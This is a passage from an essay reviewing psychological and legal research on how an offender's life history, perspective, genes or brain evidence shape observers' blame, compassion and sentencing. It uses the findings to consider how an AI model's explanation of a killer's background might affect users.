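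Journalists meet the same suspicion. In November 2017 the *New York Times* published a profile of Tony Hovater, a white nationalist. The reporter wanted to understand how an intelligent man from a middle-class home had ended up at the extremes of American politics, and described Hovater's wedding registry and the television shows he enjoyed. Many readers were angry, and one complained that Nazi sympathisers should not be "humanized and normalized". *Evaluations of Empathizers Depend on the Target of Empathy* (Wang and Todd, 2021) opens with this episode and reports seven experiments on how observers judge people who show empathy.

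In the first experiment, a woman called Ann tells a stranger, Beth, that organising an event for her employer has left her stressed and unable to sleep. Ann works either for a children's hospital or for Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group. Beth replies either that she feels for Ann and can put herself in Ann's shoes, or just "Okay, I see." Participants rated how much they liked, respected and trusted Beth, and how much they would want her as a friend. On a scale from 1 to 7, empathy raised Beth's average rating from 4.46 to 5.33 when Ann worked for the hospital. When Ann worked for Aryan Nations, the averages were 3.80 without empathy and 4.01 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

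A later experiment with 452 participants used only the white supremacist version of Ann. Beth either showed empathy or told Ann that she was getting what she deserved. Participants rated the condemning Beth 4.81 on average and the empathic Beth 3.58 (d = 0.73), though they still rated the empathic Beth as warmer. In the last experiment, participants preferred condemnation when Ann's stress came from her work for the group, but preferred empathy when it came from cancer. So observers accept some sympathy for a white supremacist, and seem to object to it most when it concerns what they condemn her for.

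In one experiment, Wang and Todd also asked participants what Beth thought of Ann. Participants took Beth's empathy as a sign that she liked Ann, though less so when Ann was a white supremacist. But Beth does not explain anything, whereas an assistant could describe what led Daniel to kill without saying that it feels for him. If its explanation is also warm, a user may react to the warmth. It is also unclear whether people attribute attitudes to a chatbot as readily as to Beth or a psychologist.

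### Taking the wrongdoer's perspective

Most of this research divides explanations into those about the person and those about the situation. Korman, Cusimano and colleagues (2014), in *Not so bad after all*, argue that this division is outdated and fails for intentional acts, which people explain by the agent's reasons. Readers who ignored a situational explanation when they judged a perpetrator might still have responded to one that gave his reasons.

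Research on perspective-taking, or imagining how things look to someone else, comes closer to this. Lucas, Galinsky and Murnighan (2016) propose in *An Intention-Based Account of Perspective-Taking* that it amplifies whatever intentions people first attributed to the wrongdoer. Imagining Daniel's point of view should therefore make the user condemn him less if she thinks he meant to protect his friends, and more if she thinks he wanted to watch a man die.

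Three studies measured or manipulated the intentions that participants attributed to a wrongdoer. Participants who thought these intentions were malevolent condemned the wrongdoer more after taking his perspective. Perspective-taking also made people more willing to punish a wrongdoer at a cost to themselves, but empathy did not make them more punitive. A detailed account of a wrongdoer's thinking might therefore raise one user's blame and lower another's, and an average across users could hide both changes.

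Li, Leidner and Fernandez-Campos (2020), in *Stepping into Perpetrators' Shoes*, found a split of this kind. They focused on people whose own side had done wrong, and drew on the psychologist Roy Baumeister's warning that people who try to see a crime as its perpetrator does may come to play down the harm, because perpetrators tend to do so.

In their third experiment, 464 Americans read a short news story about an officer who abused a prisoner near the border between Iran and Afghanistan. In some versions the officer was American and the prisoner Iranian, and in others it was the reverse. The researchers told half the participants to imagine what the officer was thinking and feeling, and to summarise the story from his perspective. They told the rest to stay objective and detached. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 9, how far the officer's country should be punished, pay compensation and apologise.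 The averages below are estimates for people who identified strongly or weakly with the United States.

| Officer | Identification with the US | Detached | Officer's perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | Strong | 4.79 | 4.12 |
| American | Weak | 5.79 | 6.42 |
| Iranian | Strong | 6.90 | 6.87 |
| Iranian | Weak | 5.64 | 5.28 |

When the officer was American, taking his perspective lowered support for punishment among people who identified strongly with their country and raised it among those who identified weakly. Both changes were about a third of a standard deviation and barely reached statistical significance. Neither change was significant when the officer was Iranian. Li and colleagues suggest that the weakly identified Americans saw worse intentions in the American officer to begin with, as Lucas and colleagues would predict, but this experiment did not measure those perceptions.

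In an earlier experiment with 246 Jewish Israelis, participants who said they had tried to see things as their own side's soldiers did were also much more likely to agree with statements that played down the abuse (a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match). One of these statements was that the detainees deserved the treatment they received. Agreeing with that means justifying the abuse rather than excusing it, so taking the soldiers' perspective may partly involve justifying what they did. The correlation doesn't show which came first, since people who already thought the abuse acceptable may have found it easier to take the soldiers' perspective.

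Participants in these experiments rated what should happen to a country, and their ratings may not track how much people blame the individual officer. The comparison group in the third experiment was told to stay detached, which is not how most people read the news, so the gap between the two groups could come partly from that detachment. All the participants belonged to the perpetrator's nation or the victim's, whereas many people who ask an assistant about a crime have no connection with either side. Li and colleagues call for more research on neutral third parties.

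## Experiments and jury studies on an offender's life history

Miller's participants were no more lenient when they read a situational explanation than when they read a dispositional one. Stories about how an offender came to have a bad character seem to have more effect. Michael Gill, a psychologist at Lehigh University, and Stephanie Cerce named these stories historicist narratives. Their 2017 paper, *He Never Willed to Have the Will He Has*, reports six experiments in which people who read such a narrative blamed the offender less than people who received no explanation. Miller's participants all received an explanation.

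### The office bully

In one experiment, all participants read about James, who deliberately humiliates the people who work under him. Some also read that his father had abused him physically and emotionally, which led James to believe that bullying is "the way of the world". Participants then rated statements such as "I feel moral anger". Those who had read about the abuse gave lower ratings.

Pity does not seem to explain why participants blamed James less. Gill and Cerce used statements such as "James must have cried a lot as a little boy" to measure how much participants thought he had suffered, and found that this was unrelated to how much they blamed him. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* (Alam and Gill, 2026) describes another version, in which James's parents spoiled him and he grew up arrogant. That story also lowered blame, though it gave participants little reason to pity him.

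Both stories weakened participants' belief in James's control of self-formation, making them less likely to agree that he "had free will in terms of initially BECOMING a bully". The stories didn't change participants' belief in his freedom of action. They strongly agreed that he could choose to stop, whether or not they had read a story. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Gill writes that the stories in the six experiments reduced blame for every offence, from intellectual arrogance to multiple murders.

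Gill and Cerce conclude that the stories lower blame *by* lowering perceived control of self-formation. To test this they used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a story lowers the average rating of James's control over his character by 0.6 points. Suppose also that, among people who read the same text, those who rate his control one point higher are 0.3 points angrier. The part of the effect that runs through control of self-formation is then

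0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 points of anger.

The 0.3 is the weak point because researchers can randomly assign people to read a story, but not to hold a belief about how James became a bully. People who are less angry at him for some other reason may be more willing to say that he never chose to become one, and the analysis would give much the same result.

Gill uses "blame" to mean a hostile emotion, so these experiments are mostly about anger. Gill and Cerce also found that the stories weakened participants' wish to make the offender suffer, for instance by destroying his property or publicly humiliating him, but not their wish to push him, without violence, to become a better person. Zungu and Gill (2019), in *When You Have Nothing Nice to Say*, report that such stories also soften what people say to a wrongdoer.

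This resembles the attitude of Pickard's clinicians, but not perfectly. Wanting a bully like James to improve is about his future, so a person could want that while taking Strawson's objective attitude and seeing him as a problem to manage. But the participants didn't doubt that James could choose to stop, as they probably would have if they had taken that attitude.

On the strict view of childhoods, the drop in anger is erosion, because James can still stop humiliating people. On the lenient view, it may be a correction, if participants who read only about the bullying overestimated how much James had shaped his own character. But if Watson is right to doubt that anyone has much control over their character, then excusing only the offenders whose life stories one happens to have read is unfair to the others.

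### A mock jury for Robert Harris

People often discuss a crime with others before they settle on an opinion. Gill and Zungu (2023), in *What do other people think he deserves*, therefore repeated the experiment with small groups, using the case of Robert Harris. Each group met in the laboratory and consisted of two or three psychology students and a young woman who posed as another student but followed the researchers' script. The analysis covered 520 students in 192 of these "juries".

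Every jury saw Harris's mug shot next to a picture of a lawyer and listened to a recorded account of the murders. Some heard nothing else. For the others, a different lawyer then appeared on the screen and a second narrator told them about Harris's childhood and how it had deformed his character. The jury then had ten minutes to discuss how blameworthy he was, and the researchers' confederate took one of these roles:

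- In juries that had heard only about the crime, she stayed neutral, remarking for example that she had never had to decide a case like this.
- In some juries that had heard the life history, she stayed neutral in the same way.
- In others she argued that they should ignore the history, because "he wasn't forced to be a murderer".
- In the rest she argued that they should give it great weight: "It's no wonder he became what he did."

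When she argued for a side, she made about three scripted arguments per discussion. Afterwards the students went to separate rooms, filled in an anonymous questionnaire and dropped it into a locked ballot box. Gill and Zungu wanted to know what the students privately thought, not what they would say in front of the others.

The table compares each set of juries that heard the life history with the juries that heard only about the crime. The figures are Cohen's d, with a minus sign for a decrease.

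| Students' ratings | Confederate neutral | "Ignore the history" | "Give it weight" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage at Harris | −0.48 | −0.44 | −0.72 |
| Compassion for Harris | +0.73 | +0.73 | +1.06 |
| His control of self-formation | −0.42 | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.52 |
| His freedom of action | near 0 (not significant) | +0.20 (not quite significant) | −0.28 |

Students rated their outrage on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.19. When the confederate was neutral, the offender's life history lowered outrage by 0.48 standard deviations, or about 0.57 points. The history still lowered outrage by about 0.52 points when she told students to ignore it, and by about 0.86 points when she told them to give it weight.

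These are medium-sized effects, but even the most lenient juries were, on average, outraged by Harris. The average across all 520 students was 5.58. If the four conditions were roughly equal in size, the averages were about 6.1 for students who heard only about the crime and 5.2 for those who heard the history from the narrator and then a fellow student arguing for it.

With a neutral confederate, students' compassion rose by about 1.2 points, twice as much as their outrage fell, though average compassion overall was only 3.0. These results fit Jones's point that pity and indignation can coexist. When the confederate argued for giving weight to the history, the fall in outrage went along with a weaker wish to see prison officers treat Harris harshly, but compassion was not significantly related to that wish.

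All the juries talked for ten minutes, so a longer discussion can't explain why some were calmer. But the juries that heard the life history listened for longer before their discussion began. A second lawyer also addressed them, which may have led them to think there was a respectable case for leniency.

### What the arguments changed

When the confederate was neutral, the students' beliefs followed the same pattern as in the James experiment. They thought Harris had less control over what he became, but was no less able to hold back when he committed the murders.

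The argument for ignoring Harris's history changed students' beliefs as intended. Those who heard it rated his control of self-formation about as high as students who knew nothing of his childhood did. But the argument didn't restore their outrage. This is odd if the history makes people less outraged by convincing them that Harris did not make himself cruel, because talking them out of that belief should then make them more outraged again.

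So perceived control of self-formation is probably not the whole explanation. The story may also calm people by making them feel compassion, which the confederate's arguments did not reduce at all. Or people may lose their anger at a murderer more easily than a good argument can restore it.

The argument for giving weight to the history lowered perceived freedom of action by about 0.36 points on the seven-point scale, which the story alone had not done. Gill and Zungu's mediation analysis linked the extra fall in outrage to this drop in perceived freedom. The extra fall was small (d = 0.24 compared with a neutral confederate), and its 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.003 to 0.47, barely excluded zero.

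These students had heard the same facts about Harris as the students with a neutral confederate, so by the standard proposed earlier, their additional leniency looks like erosion. Gill and Zungu partly disagree. They think it is reasonable to infer that a man with a deformed character was less free to act well. They question the usual view, that Harris could not help having a cruel character but could still have chosen not to act on it, because people who hold it have to explain where that choice would come from, if not from his character. On this reading, the confederate made students notice an implication they had missed.

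That defence works only if the implication is sound. The confederate argued that Harris had little chance of turning out otherwise, but the life of Harris's brother makes this doubtful. Smith's account of self-control also gives a reason to distinguish what a man is like from what he was able to do on a particular afternoon. A student who accepted the confederate's argument had moved from thinking that how Harris turned out was unsurprising (Watson's "No wonder!") to thinking it was inevitable ("It had to be!").

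An AI assistant that explains why Daniel shot a stranger may both tell his story and comment on it. If users react as the students did, a user who reads only the story will probably become somewhat less angry but still think that Daniel could have refused. If the assistant adds that anyone with such a father would have ended up the same way, she may start to doubt that he could have. A reminder that nobody forced him might protect her belief in his responsibility without restoring her anger. These are guesses, since users may give a chatbot's opinion more or less weight than a fellow student's.

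### When a life story counts for less

Gill and Ungson (2018) also used the Harris case, but had participants play either a prosecutor writing arguments for harshness or a defence lawyer writing arguments for mercy. Some in each role had read about Harris's childhood, while the rest knew only about the murders. The researchers then told everyone the role play was over, gave them unrelated questionnaires and asked for their personal opinions of Harris.

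Among participants who had read about Harris's childhood, those who had played defenders blamed him less than those who had played prosecutors. According to Alam and Gill, the defenders seem to have persuaded themselves. The more they had argued that Harris's childhood severely limited his freedom of action, the less they blamed him afterwards. The students who wrote justifications on behalf of a corporation similarly became more lenient. Because the researchers assigned the roles, the gap between defenders and prosecutors can't reflect anything about Harris. But the gap doesn't show which side was further from the right answer, because playing a prosecutor may have taught people to dismiss a history that deserved some weight.

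The effect also depends on who tells the story. Gill and Thalla (2020), in *When history becomes his story*, compared narratives written from an objective perspective with ones written from the offender's. In three experiments, the offender's version made readers less lenient, even though it invited them to see things from his side. Readers seem to infer that an offender who understands how his past damaged him must also understand the suffering he causes, and so should know better. In the third experiment, this happened whether or not the harm he inflicted was similar to the harm he had suffered.

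A user who asks an assistant about Daniel gets an outsider's account, the kind that Gill and Thalla found more effective at lowering blame. An answer based on Daniel's own statements about his childhood might have less effect, or might make the user think worse of him.

Some people consider one offender's life history but ignore another's. In a study by Gill and Pizzuto, which Gill and Zungu summarise, White participants read about a violent offender whose father had taught him that being a man required violence. Participants who held Black people responsible for racial gaps in education and crime took this history into account when the offender was White but not when he was Black. Two users who read the same explanation from an assistant could therefore feel different amounts of sympathy for the offender, and a user who read equally good explanations of two offenders could sympathise more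 with one of them.

People also differ in how readily they think of an offender's past without prompting. Gill, Andreychik and Getty (2021), in *Those who ignore the past are doomed…to be heartless*, call this habit lay historicism. They measure it by describing people such as Sarah, who tells her children that they are lazy and worthless, and asking to what extent her life history is a major reason for her cruelty. Across eight studies, people with higher scores tended to be more compassionate and less inclined to blame. In one study, participants met an irresponsible peer face to face.

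All eight studies were correlational, and some of the associations were modest. Among 151 students in the first study, the correlation between lay historicism and general compassion for strangers was 0.21. Their average historicism score was 4.06 out of 5, so most of them already agreed, when asked in a questionnaire, that life history matters. They may not think of it when they hear about a murder. Gill and colleagues also argue that if everybody habitually assumed that offenders had a formative past, describing one could not make as much difference as it does. An assistant's story about Daniel would then matter most to users who had not already imagined such a past for him.

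Gill and colleagues also found that compassion and blame have different sources. Historicists are more compassionate because they assume that people who behave badly have suffered, and less inclined to blame because they doubt that people create their own character. This fits the James experiment better than the Harris experiment, where the mediation analysis linked both blame and compassion to control of self-formation, though it did not test perceived suffering as an alternative.

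In *On shifting the blame to humanity*, Gill and Getty (2016) found that historicist narratives, which explain a transgressor's character through his life history, made people more compassionate toward him but more disdainful of humanity. Readers who learn that a cruel man was mistreated as a child may shift part of the blame from him to people in general.

### Abused defendants and capital juries

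Lawyers have long presented defendants' life histories to juries, especially in American death penalty cases. After a jury convicts someone of capital murder, jurors choose between death and a lesser punishment in a separate sentencing phase. The prosecution presents aggravating factors, such as earlier violence, and the defence presents mitigating ones, such as childhood abuse.

Stevenson, Bottoms and Diamond (2010), in *Jurors' discussions of a defendant's history of child abuse and alcohol abuse*, studied how mock jurors talked about this kind of evidence after watching a re-enacted sentencing phase. The researchers coded each remark about the abuse according to whether the juror treated it as mitigating, treated it as aggravating or argued for setting it aside. Gill and Zungu quote an example of each:

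- "The conditions of his childhood threw him into this."
- "Maybe the damn kid deserved to be beat by his dad."
- "Not every abused person ends up killing someone."

Remarks of the last kind were the most common. Jurors were more likely to dismiss the abuse or hold it against the defendant than to count it in his favour, and this tendency was stronger among those who supported the death penalty more. The remark that not every abused person kills resembles Dershowitz's objection to the premenstrual syndrome defence, and it does not rebut the claim that the abuse only made restraint harder.

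Jurors who do feel compassion may find it hard to defend. In *Emotion, Authority, and Death*, Lynch and Haney (2015) analysed video recordings of 90 mock juries of four to seven people. The defendant had been severely abused as a child. Jurors often expressed anger at him, and the others treated this as normal. Jurors also expressed compassion fairly often, but others sometimes criticised it as too emotional. The analysis was qualitative, so it describes how jurors tried to influence each other but doesn't measure whether they succeeded.

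Lynch and Haney (2011), in *Mapping the Racial Bias of the White Male Capital Juror*, found that white men on mock juries were significantly more likely to sentence Black defendants to death than women and nonwhite jurors were, partly because they saw the facts and the defendant differently. Lynch and Haney suggest that a life history may not help a Black defendant much because people empathize more easily with those who seem similar to themselves, and many white jurors have no framework for understanding how discrimination and deprivation can shape a life. If so, these jurors are least able to understand the life histories of the defendants most affected by discrimination and deprivation.

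Mock jurors know that nobody will die because of their decision, but the Capital Jury Project interviewed people who had served on real capital juries. Foglia (2023), a criminologist who has worked on the project for 25 years, describes interviews of three to four hours with 1,198 jurors in 14 states. In *Empirical Studies Summaries*, a survey of this research, Williams (2021) reports that almost half of the jurors thought they knew what the punishment should be before the sentencing phase began, so many of them had made up their minds before they heard the defendant's life history. Williams also reports that jurors may react badly to an expert witness for the defence unless other witnesses and information support the expert's testimony.

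Other evidence from real cases gives more support to the idea that life histories make jurors more lenient. The Death Penalty Information Center describes the trial of David Barnett, whom a Missouri jury unanimously sentenced to death in 1997. His lawyer had presented some evidence of abuse and mental illness but did not call at least 11 available witnesses who could have said much more. Eighteen years later the jury's foreman, Andrew Dazey, learned in detail what had happened to Barnett as a small child, and said there was "no way" he would have voted for death. One man's guess isn't strong evidence, but it suggests that a brief mention of abuse and a full account of it may have very different effects.

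*The focal concerns of jurors evaluating mitigation* examines 205 verdict forms from 171 juries in federal capital cases. When the form invited jurors to add mitigating factors that the defence had not listed, about four in ten juries did. They were less likely to do so for White defendants than for others. This makes it harder to conclude that jurors always reserve their sympathy for White defendants, but it does not directly contradict Lynch and Haney, since a jury can add a mitigating factor and still vote for death.

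Meixner (2025) studied sentencing in federal courts, where judges set the punishment in ordinary cases. An additional 1,000 words of mitigation about a defendant's personal circumstances predicted a sentence about 13 per cent shorter. For the most part, Meixner did not find that race or politics substantially affected how well mitigation worked. The extra words may not have caused the whole difference, because a defendant with a more diligent lawyer or more to say in his favour might have received a shorter sentence anyway.

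### Why the findings seem to clash

In experiments by Gill and his colleagues, learning of a wrongdoer's unfortunate history reliably makes people less angry, but many of Stevenson's jurors wanted to disregard such a history. Earlier experiments on individual readers had also often found little or no effect. Gill's explanation, in Medical Xpress' *Research finds we can civilize punishment by learning a perpetrator's unfortunate history* (2017), is that a history has an effect when it explains the wrongdoer's bad character, but not when it is merely a "sob story" about his awful life. If a lawyer shows only that a defendant suffered, jurors can reply that plenty of people suffer. That reply is less effective if she shows how the suffering taught him to regard other people as enemies.

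The spoiled version of James supports this, because it explains his character and contains almost no suffering. An experiment that Gill and Zungu cite also supports it. People in the experiment gave weight to an abusive childhood only when they also learned a scientific reason why it mattered, such as that early abuse breaks the social bonds a child needs to develop well. But horrifying detail seems to have changed the foreman's mind in the Barnett case, and that looks more like evidence of suffering than a theory of character.

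The clash is also smaller than Gill and Zungu's review of earlier research suggests. Two years before that review, Gill and colleagues cited several studies in which offenders with a history of abuse were more likely to receive mercy, such as being spared a death sentence.

Some of the remaining conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Stevenson and colleagues recorded what jurors said to one another, while the Harris experiment measured outrage. A juror who says "ignore his childhood" is trying to persuade the others, and may be doing so because she senses that she or they have begun to feel sorry for the defendant. The Harris experiment tested this argument, modelled on the remarks of Stevenson's jurors, and found that it did not weaken the effect of the life history on outrage. Jurors could therefore dismiss an abusive childhood in discussion and still be less angry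 than if they had never heard of it.

The choice of outcome measure matters just as much. Before the private questionnaires, each of Gill and Zungu's juries voted on whether Harris should die. Only 16 per cent chose death, and the figure did not differ significantly between conditions, probably because many of the students opposed the death penalty. If Gill and Zungu had recorded only the verdicts, they would have concluded that Harris's childhood made no difference.

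Real capital jurors also differ from psychology students. Courts exclude people whose opposition to the death penalty would stop them from applying the law. According to Lynch and Haney, this leaves juries that are disproportionately white, male, older and conservative. In Stevenson's study, supporters of the death penalty argued against giving weight to abuse more often than others did. But another study that Gill and Zungu cite found that an offender's history had a larger mitigating effect among supporters, since opponents favour compassionate punishment whatever the history. Both findings could be true if supporters resist such evidence more but also have more room to change their minds.

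The timing differs too. Gill and Zungu's students heard about Harris's childhood minutes after they heard about his crimes, whereas many real jurors had listened to weeks of evidence about a murder and chosen a punishment before they heard about the murderer's early life. People who ask an assistant about a stranger in the news are more like the students, because they have only just formed an impression and haven't committed to a judgment. Someone who asks why her own father beat her has had years to judge him, and none of these experiments shows whether a few paragraphs about his childhood would change her judgment.

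## Experiments on genes, brains and determinism

In one of the experiments on childhood abuse, people gave weight to the abuse only after they learned a scientific reason it mattered. Scientific language may therefore lead people to excuse a wrongdoer when an ordinary life story would not. An assistant could tell the user that beatings in childhood change how the brain controls impulses, or that Daniel may carry a gene variant linked to violence. These are causal-history explanations, like the sentence about his father, but they are about Daniel's body, and she may find it harder to blame him for what his body made him do.

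### Brain chemistry and abusive parents

Monterosso, Royzman and Schwartz (2005), in *Explaining Away Responsibility*, gave college students and suburban residents questionnaires about people who had behaved badly. Each story included a factor that helped explain the behaviour, either physiological, such as a chemical imbalance, or experiential, such as abusive parents. The researchers also varied how commonly people with that condition or history behave the same way, and how much the threat of punishment deters them.

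Participants excused the wrongdoer more when the cause was physiological, and how well the cause predicted the behaviour mattered less. In their newspaper article about the experiment, *Did Your Brain Make You Do It?*, Schwartz and Monterosso add that a brain characteristic weakly linked to violence excused people more than a psychological factor strongly linked to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in 100 people with Daniel's brain chemistry become violent, and 60 in 100 people with his kind of childhood do. Participants like these would probably excuse him more if told the shooting was due to his brain chemistry than to his childhood, even though the childhood predicts violence much better.

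Participants tended to describe behaviour with a physiological explanation as "automatic", and were less likely to mention willpower or character. When the cause was something like childhood abuse, they often felt sympathy and sometimes blamed the person much less, but they still thought he had acted intentionally. Schwartz and Monterosso call this pattern "naïve dualism", the belief that an act comes either from a person's intentions or from the physical laws that govern the brain. They consider it a mistake, because every psychological state is also a state of the brain. If the beatings made Daniel violent, they did so by changing his brain, so a reader who excuses him because of his brain but not because of the beatings is treating them as separate causes when they are the same one.

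Schwartz and Monterosso recommend asking how strongly the cause is related to the behaviour, whatever kind of cause it is. If 1 per cent of people with a brain malfunction commit violence, blame seems as appropriate as usual, but if 99 per cent do, we might start to question that. Dershowitz reasoned similarly about premenstrual syndrome. But a strong link excuses someone only if it shows that holding back was hard. Perhaps 99 per cent of people who hate a man and have decided to kill him will shoot when they get the chance, but that hatred and decision are exactly what we blame them for. The question about deterrence comes closer to testing whether holding back was hard, since a man who would have stopped for fear of prison was able to stop. Participants took deterrence into account only when the cause was physiological.

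### Judges and a psychopath's gene

In *The double-edged sword*, Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012) asked 181 American state trial judges to sentence a hypothetical man for aggravated battery. All the judges learned that a psychiatrist had diagnosed him as a psychopath, someone who lacks empathy and remorse. Some also read that his psychopathy had a biological cause, a low-activity version of the MAOA gene, which codes for an enzyme that breaks down signalling chemicals such as serotonin. The defence presented the psychiatric testimony to some judges, and the prosecution presented it to the others.

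The biological evidence reduced the average sentence from 13.93 to 12.83 years and raised the share of judges who listed any mitigating factor from 29.7 to 47.8 per cent. But *Behavioral Genetics and Attributions of Moral Responsibility* (Tabb, Lebowitz and Appelbaum, 2018) notes that the two groups did not differ in how morally and legally responsible they held the man. "The judges did not let the defendant off," Aspinwall said in a statement quoted in Time's *My Brain Made Me Do It*.

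Both averages were well above nine years, which is what real courts give non-psychopaths for the same crime, according to Science News' *Psychopaths get time off for bad brains*. So the diagnosis may have added several years to the man's sentence, an increase that the genetic evidence reduced by about one year. Nobody can be sure, because no judges in the experiment sentenced him without the diagnosis. Legal scholars criticised this omission, and also objected that the researchers had told the judges treatment was not an option.

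The judges may also have given the gene more weight than it deserved. *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases* (Guillen Gonzalez, Bittlinger and colleagues, 2019) reviews the research on MAOA. In the best-known study, the low-activity variant did not significantly raise the risk of antisocial behaviour on its own, but did among males who had been maltreated as children. A later meta-analysis of many studies found no significant association between aggression and any of the gene variants it covered. If the assistant told the user that Daniel had a "gene for violence", it would be exaggerating what such a gene does and, unless somebody had tested him, inventing a fact about him, so any resulting leniency would be erosion.

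Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues repeated the experiment with German judges, who reacted differently. Judges who read the genetic evidence held the man less legally responsible, but gave him the same average prison sentence as judges who did not. When the prosecution presented the evidence, the share of judges who committed him to a secure psychiatric hospital rose from 6 to 23 per cent. The team estimates that only about 2 per cent of German judges responded to the survey, so the respondents may not be typical.

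In their own study, 317 German law students read about a psychopath who had killed his former girlfriend. Some also read that a brain injury had caused his psychopathy, and others that the MAOA gene had. On a scale from 1 ("not at all legally responsible") to 3 ("fully"), the injury explanation lowered his average rating from 2.29 to 2.05, while the gene explanation made no significant difference. Students who chose prison gave him an average of 9.15 years without a biological explanation, 10.06 with the injury and 10.54 with the gene. These differences were not significant, and they don't suggest that either explanation made the students more lenient. The researchers did not assign students to the three versions at random, which weakens the comparison.

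### Less control, more danger

A biological explanation can count against an offender as well as for him. If Daniel's genes made him violent, he may have found it harder to hold back, but he will still have the same genes when he leaves prison. The user might therefore blame him less but want him locked up longer.

Cheung and Heine (2015) looked for both effects in three experiments with 600 participants. Participants read about Patrick, a college student who stabs someone to death after an altercation. In one version a gene predisposes him to respond violently to provocation, and in another his upbringing does. Participants read in both versions that the cause makes violence four times as likely, so they had no reason to think that one predicted the stabbing better than the other.

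In the combined data, participants who read about the gene thought Patrick had less conscious control than those who read about his upbringing (d = −0.58). They also thought a defence of diminished capacity, which claims that a mental condition partly excuses the offender, fitted him better (d = 0.64). But they were more inclined to see the cause as internal to him (d = 0.67), and slightly more inclined to expect him to reoffend, though this difference was not significant.

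Cheung and Heine then used mediation analysis to estimate how each belief affected the sentence. The figures below are in standard deviations, and a minus sign in the last column means a shorter sentence.

| Belief about Patrick | Effect of the gene on the belief | Link between belief and sentence | Effect on sentence through the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| He had conscious control | −0.56 | 0.30 | −0.17 |
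| The cause was internal to him | +0.63 | 0.21 | +0.13 |
| He would reoffend | +0.22 (not significant) | 0.40 | +0.09 (not significant) |

Each row comes from a separate analysis, so the amounts in the last column should not be added together. But they are similar in size and have opposite signs, which could explain why the first two experiments found no difference in sentences. In the third, participants could choose an exact number of years rather than steps of five. They gave Patrick about 24 years if they had read about the gene and about 30 if they had read about his upbringing. As in the James experiment, the second step in each calculation is only a correlation.

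The first two experiments also included participants who read no explanation. Compared with them, those who read about Patrick's upbringing did not think he had less control. This fits the experiments on historicist narratives, where readers came to doubt that the offender had made himself what he was, but not that he could have held back. A genetic explanation seems to excuse Patrick differently, by making readers doubt that he could have held back at the moment of the stabbing. That doubt threatens accountability more, because accountability requires that he could have done otherwise.

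Participants did not seem to think much about how the gene worked. In the third experiment, some read that it gave Patrick stronger violent impulses, and others read that it weakened his control over them. Both groups rated his control about the same. The difference between stronger impulses and weaker control could matter a great deal on Smith's account of self-control, because a man with a strong impulse may still have the capacity to resist it.

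Learning about an offender's upbringing, like learning about his genes, can make people fear more violence from him. In the first experiment, participants who read about Patrick's upbringing were more likely to expect him to reoffend than those who read no explanation (d = 0.45), and those who read about his gene were more likely still (d = 0.72). Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues describe another American experiment in which evidence of childhood abuse led participants to impose longer sentences. Gill's participants became less angry after reading about such a childhood. These two results are compatible because people can become less angry at an offender but more eager to keep him away from others.

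### Prison or hospital

A single question about prison cannot separate punishment from other reasons for confining someone. In *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments*, Allen, Vold and colleagues (2019) therefore asked 330 American participants to choose both a prison term and a term of involuntary hospital treatment to follow it, each from 0 to 4 years. The participants read about a man who had sexually assaulted a neighbour. Some read that neurologists had found a large tumour in the part of his brain that controls impulses, others that psychologists had diagnosed an impulse control disorder, and the rest that he was healthy. The last column adds the average prison and hospital terms.

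| Expert report | Years in prison | Years in hospital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | 0.95 | 1.99 | 2.94 |
| Psychological disorder | 1.65 | 1.64 | 3.29 |
| Healthy | 2.49 | 0.46 | 2.95 |

Participants thought the man with the tumour had less free will than the man with the psychological disorder, and blamed him less. But they would still confine him for as long as the healthy man, mostly in a hospital instead of a prison.

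Perceived danger does not seem to explain the longer stay in hospital. Participants thought the man with the tumour was no more dangerous than the man with the psychological disorder, and less dangerous if surgeons had removed the tumour. Allen and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt obliged to provide medical care. If so, participants were taking something like Strawson's objective attitude towards the man with the tumour.

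Some of the leniency may have been justified, because a large tumour is better evidence that a man struggled to control himself than a diagnosis that psychologists may have based largely on his behaviour. The experiment therefore doesn't show that participants would be equally lenient if the assistant merely described Daniel's temper in terms of brain regions.

### How reliable the two effects are

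Tabb and colleagues reviewed experiments on genetic explanations and found that these generally reduce blame for conditions such as obesity and addiction, but have inconsistent effects on how people respond to wrongdoing. They think people may hold two conflicting views of genes. One is that genes are an outside force that takes away a person's choice. The other is that genes are the core of who he is, so a murderer's genes show that he is a murderer by nature. People may also accept or dismiss genetic evidence depending on what they already think of the offender, as some participants did with situational explanations.

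The evidence on brains is also mixed. Allen and colleagues list experiments in which brain evidence made mock jurors more lenient, others in which it made no difference, and one in which death sentences became more common when the prosecution presented it. *Neuroscientific explanations and the stigma of mental disorder* (Loughman and Haslam, 2018) combined experiments about people with mental disorders. Participants who read a brain explanation rated these people as more dangerous than participants who read a psychological or social one did, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also blamed them less, by a similar amount, but results varied so much across the four experiments that measured blame that the true effect could be zero. Even if the effect is real, it may not extend to crimes, since a reader who stops blaming someone for being depressed may still blame Daniel for murder.

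Lawyers seem to expect brain and genetic evidence to help the defence. *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases* (Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues) cites a survey of American cases in which prosecutors never used behavioural genetics to argue that a defendant was dangerous. *An empirical study of the use of neuroscience in sentencing* (Alimardani, 2023) examined 331 sentencing decisions from New South Wales that discussed neuroscientific evidence. The evidence appeared to contribute to the sentence in fewer than half of them, and in most of those it supported leniency. In 2009, an Italian court reduced a man's sentence because of a genetic predisposition to violence, a decision that *Ethical issues in the use of genetic predictions of aggressive behavior* treats as the first of its kind in Europe. We can't tell from these cases what the same judges would have decided without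 the evidence.

### Determinism and bypassed thoughts

Neuroscience might also make people more lenient towards everybody, not only towards someone with a particular gene, injury or brain chemistry. *Is Free Will an Illusion?* quotes a 2004 prediction by the cognitive scientists Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen that people would come to reject free will as they ordinarily conceive it. In 2014, Shariff and colleagues found some support for this prediction. According to Allen and colleagues, people who had read general information about how the brain produces behaviour recommended shorter prison sentences in mock cases.

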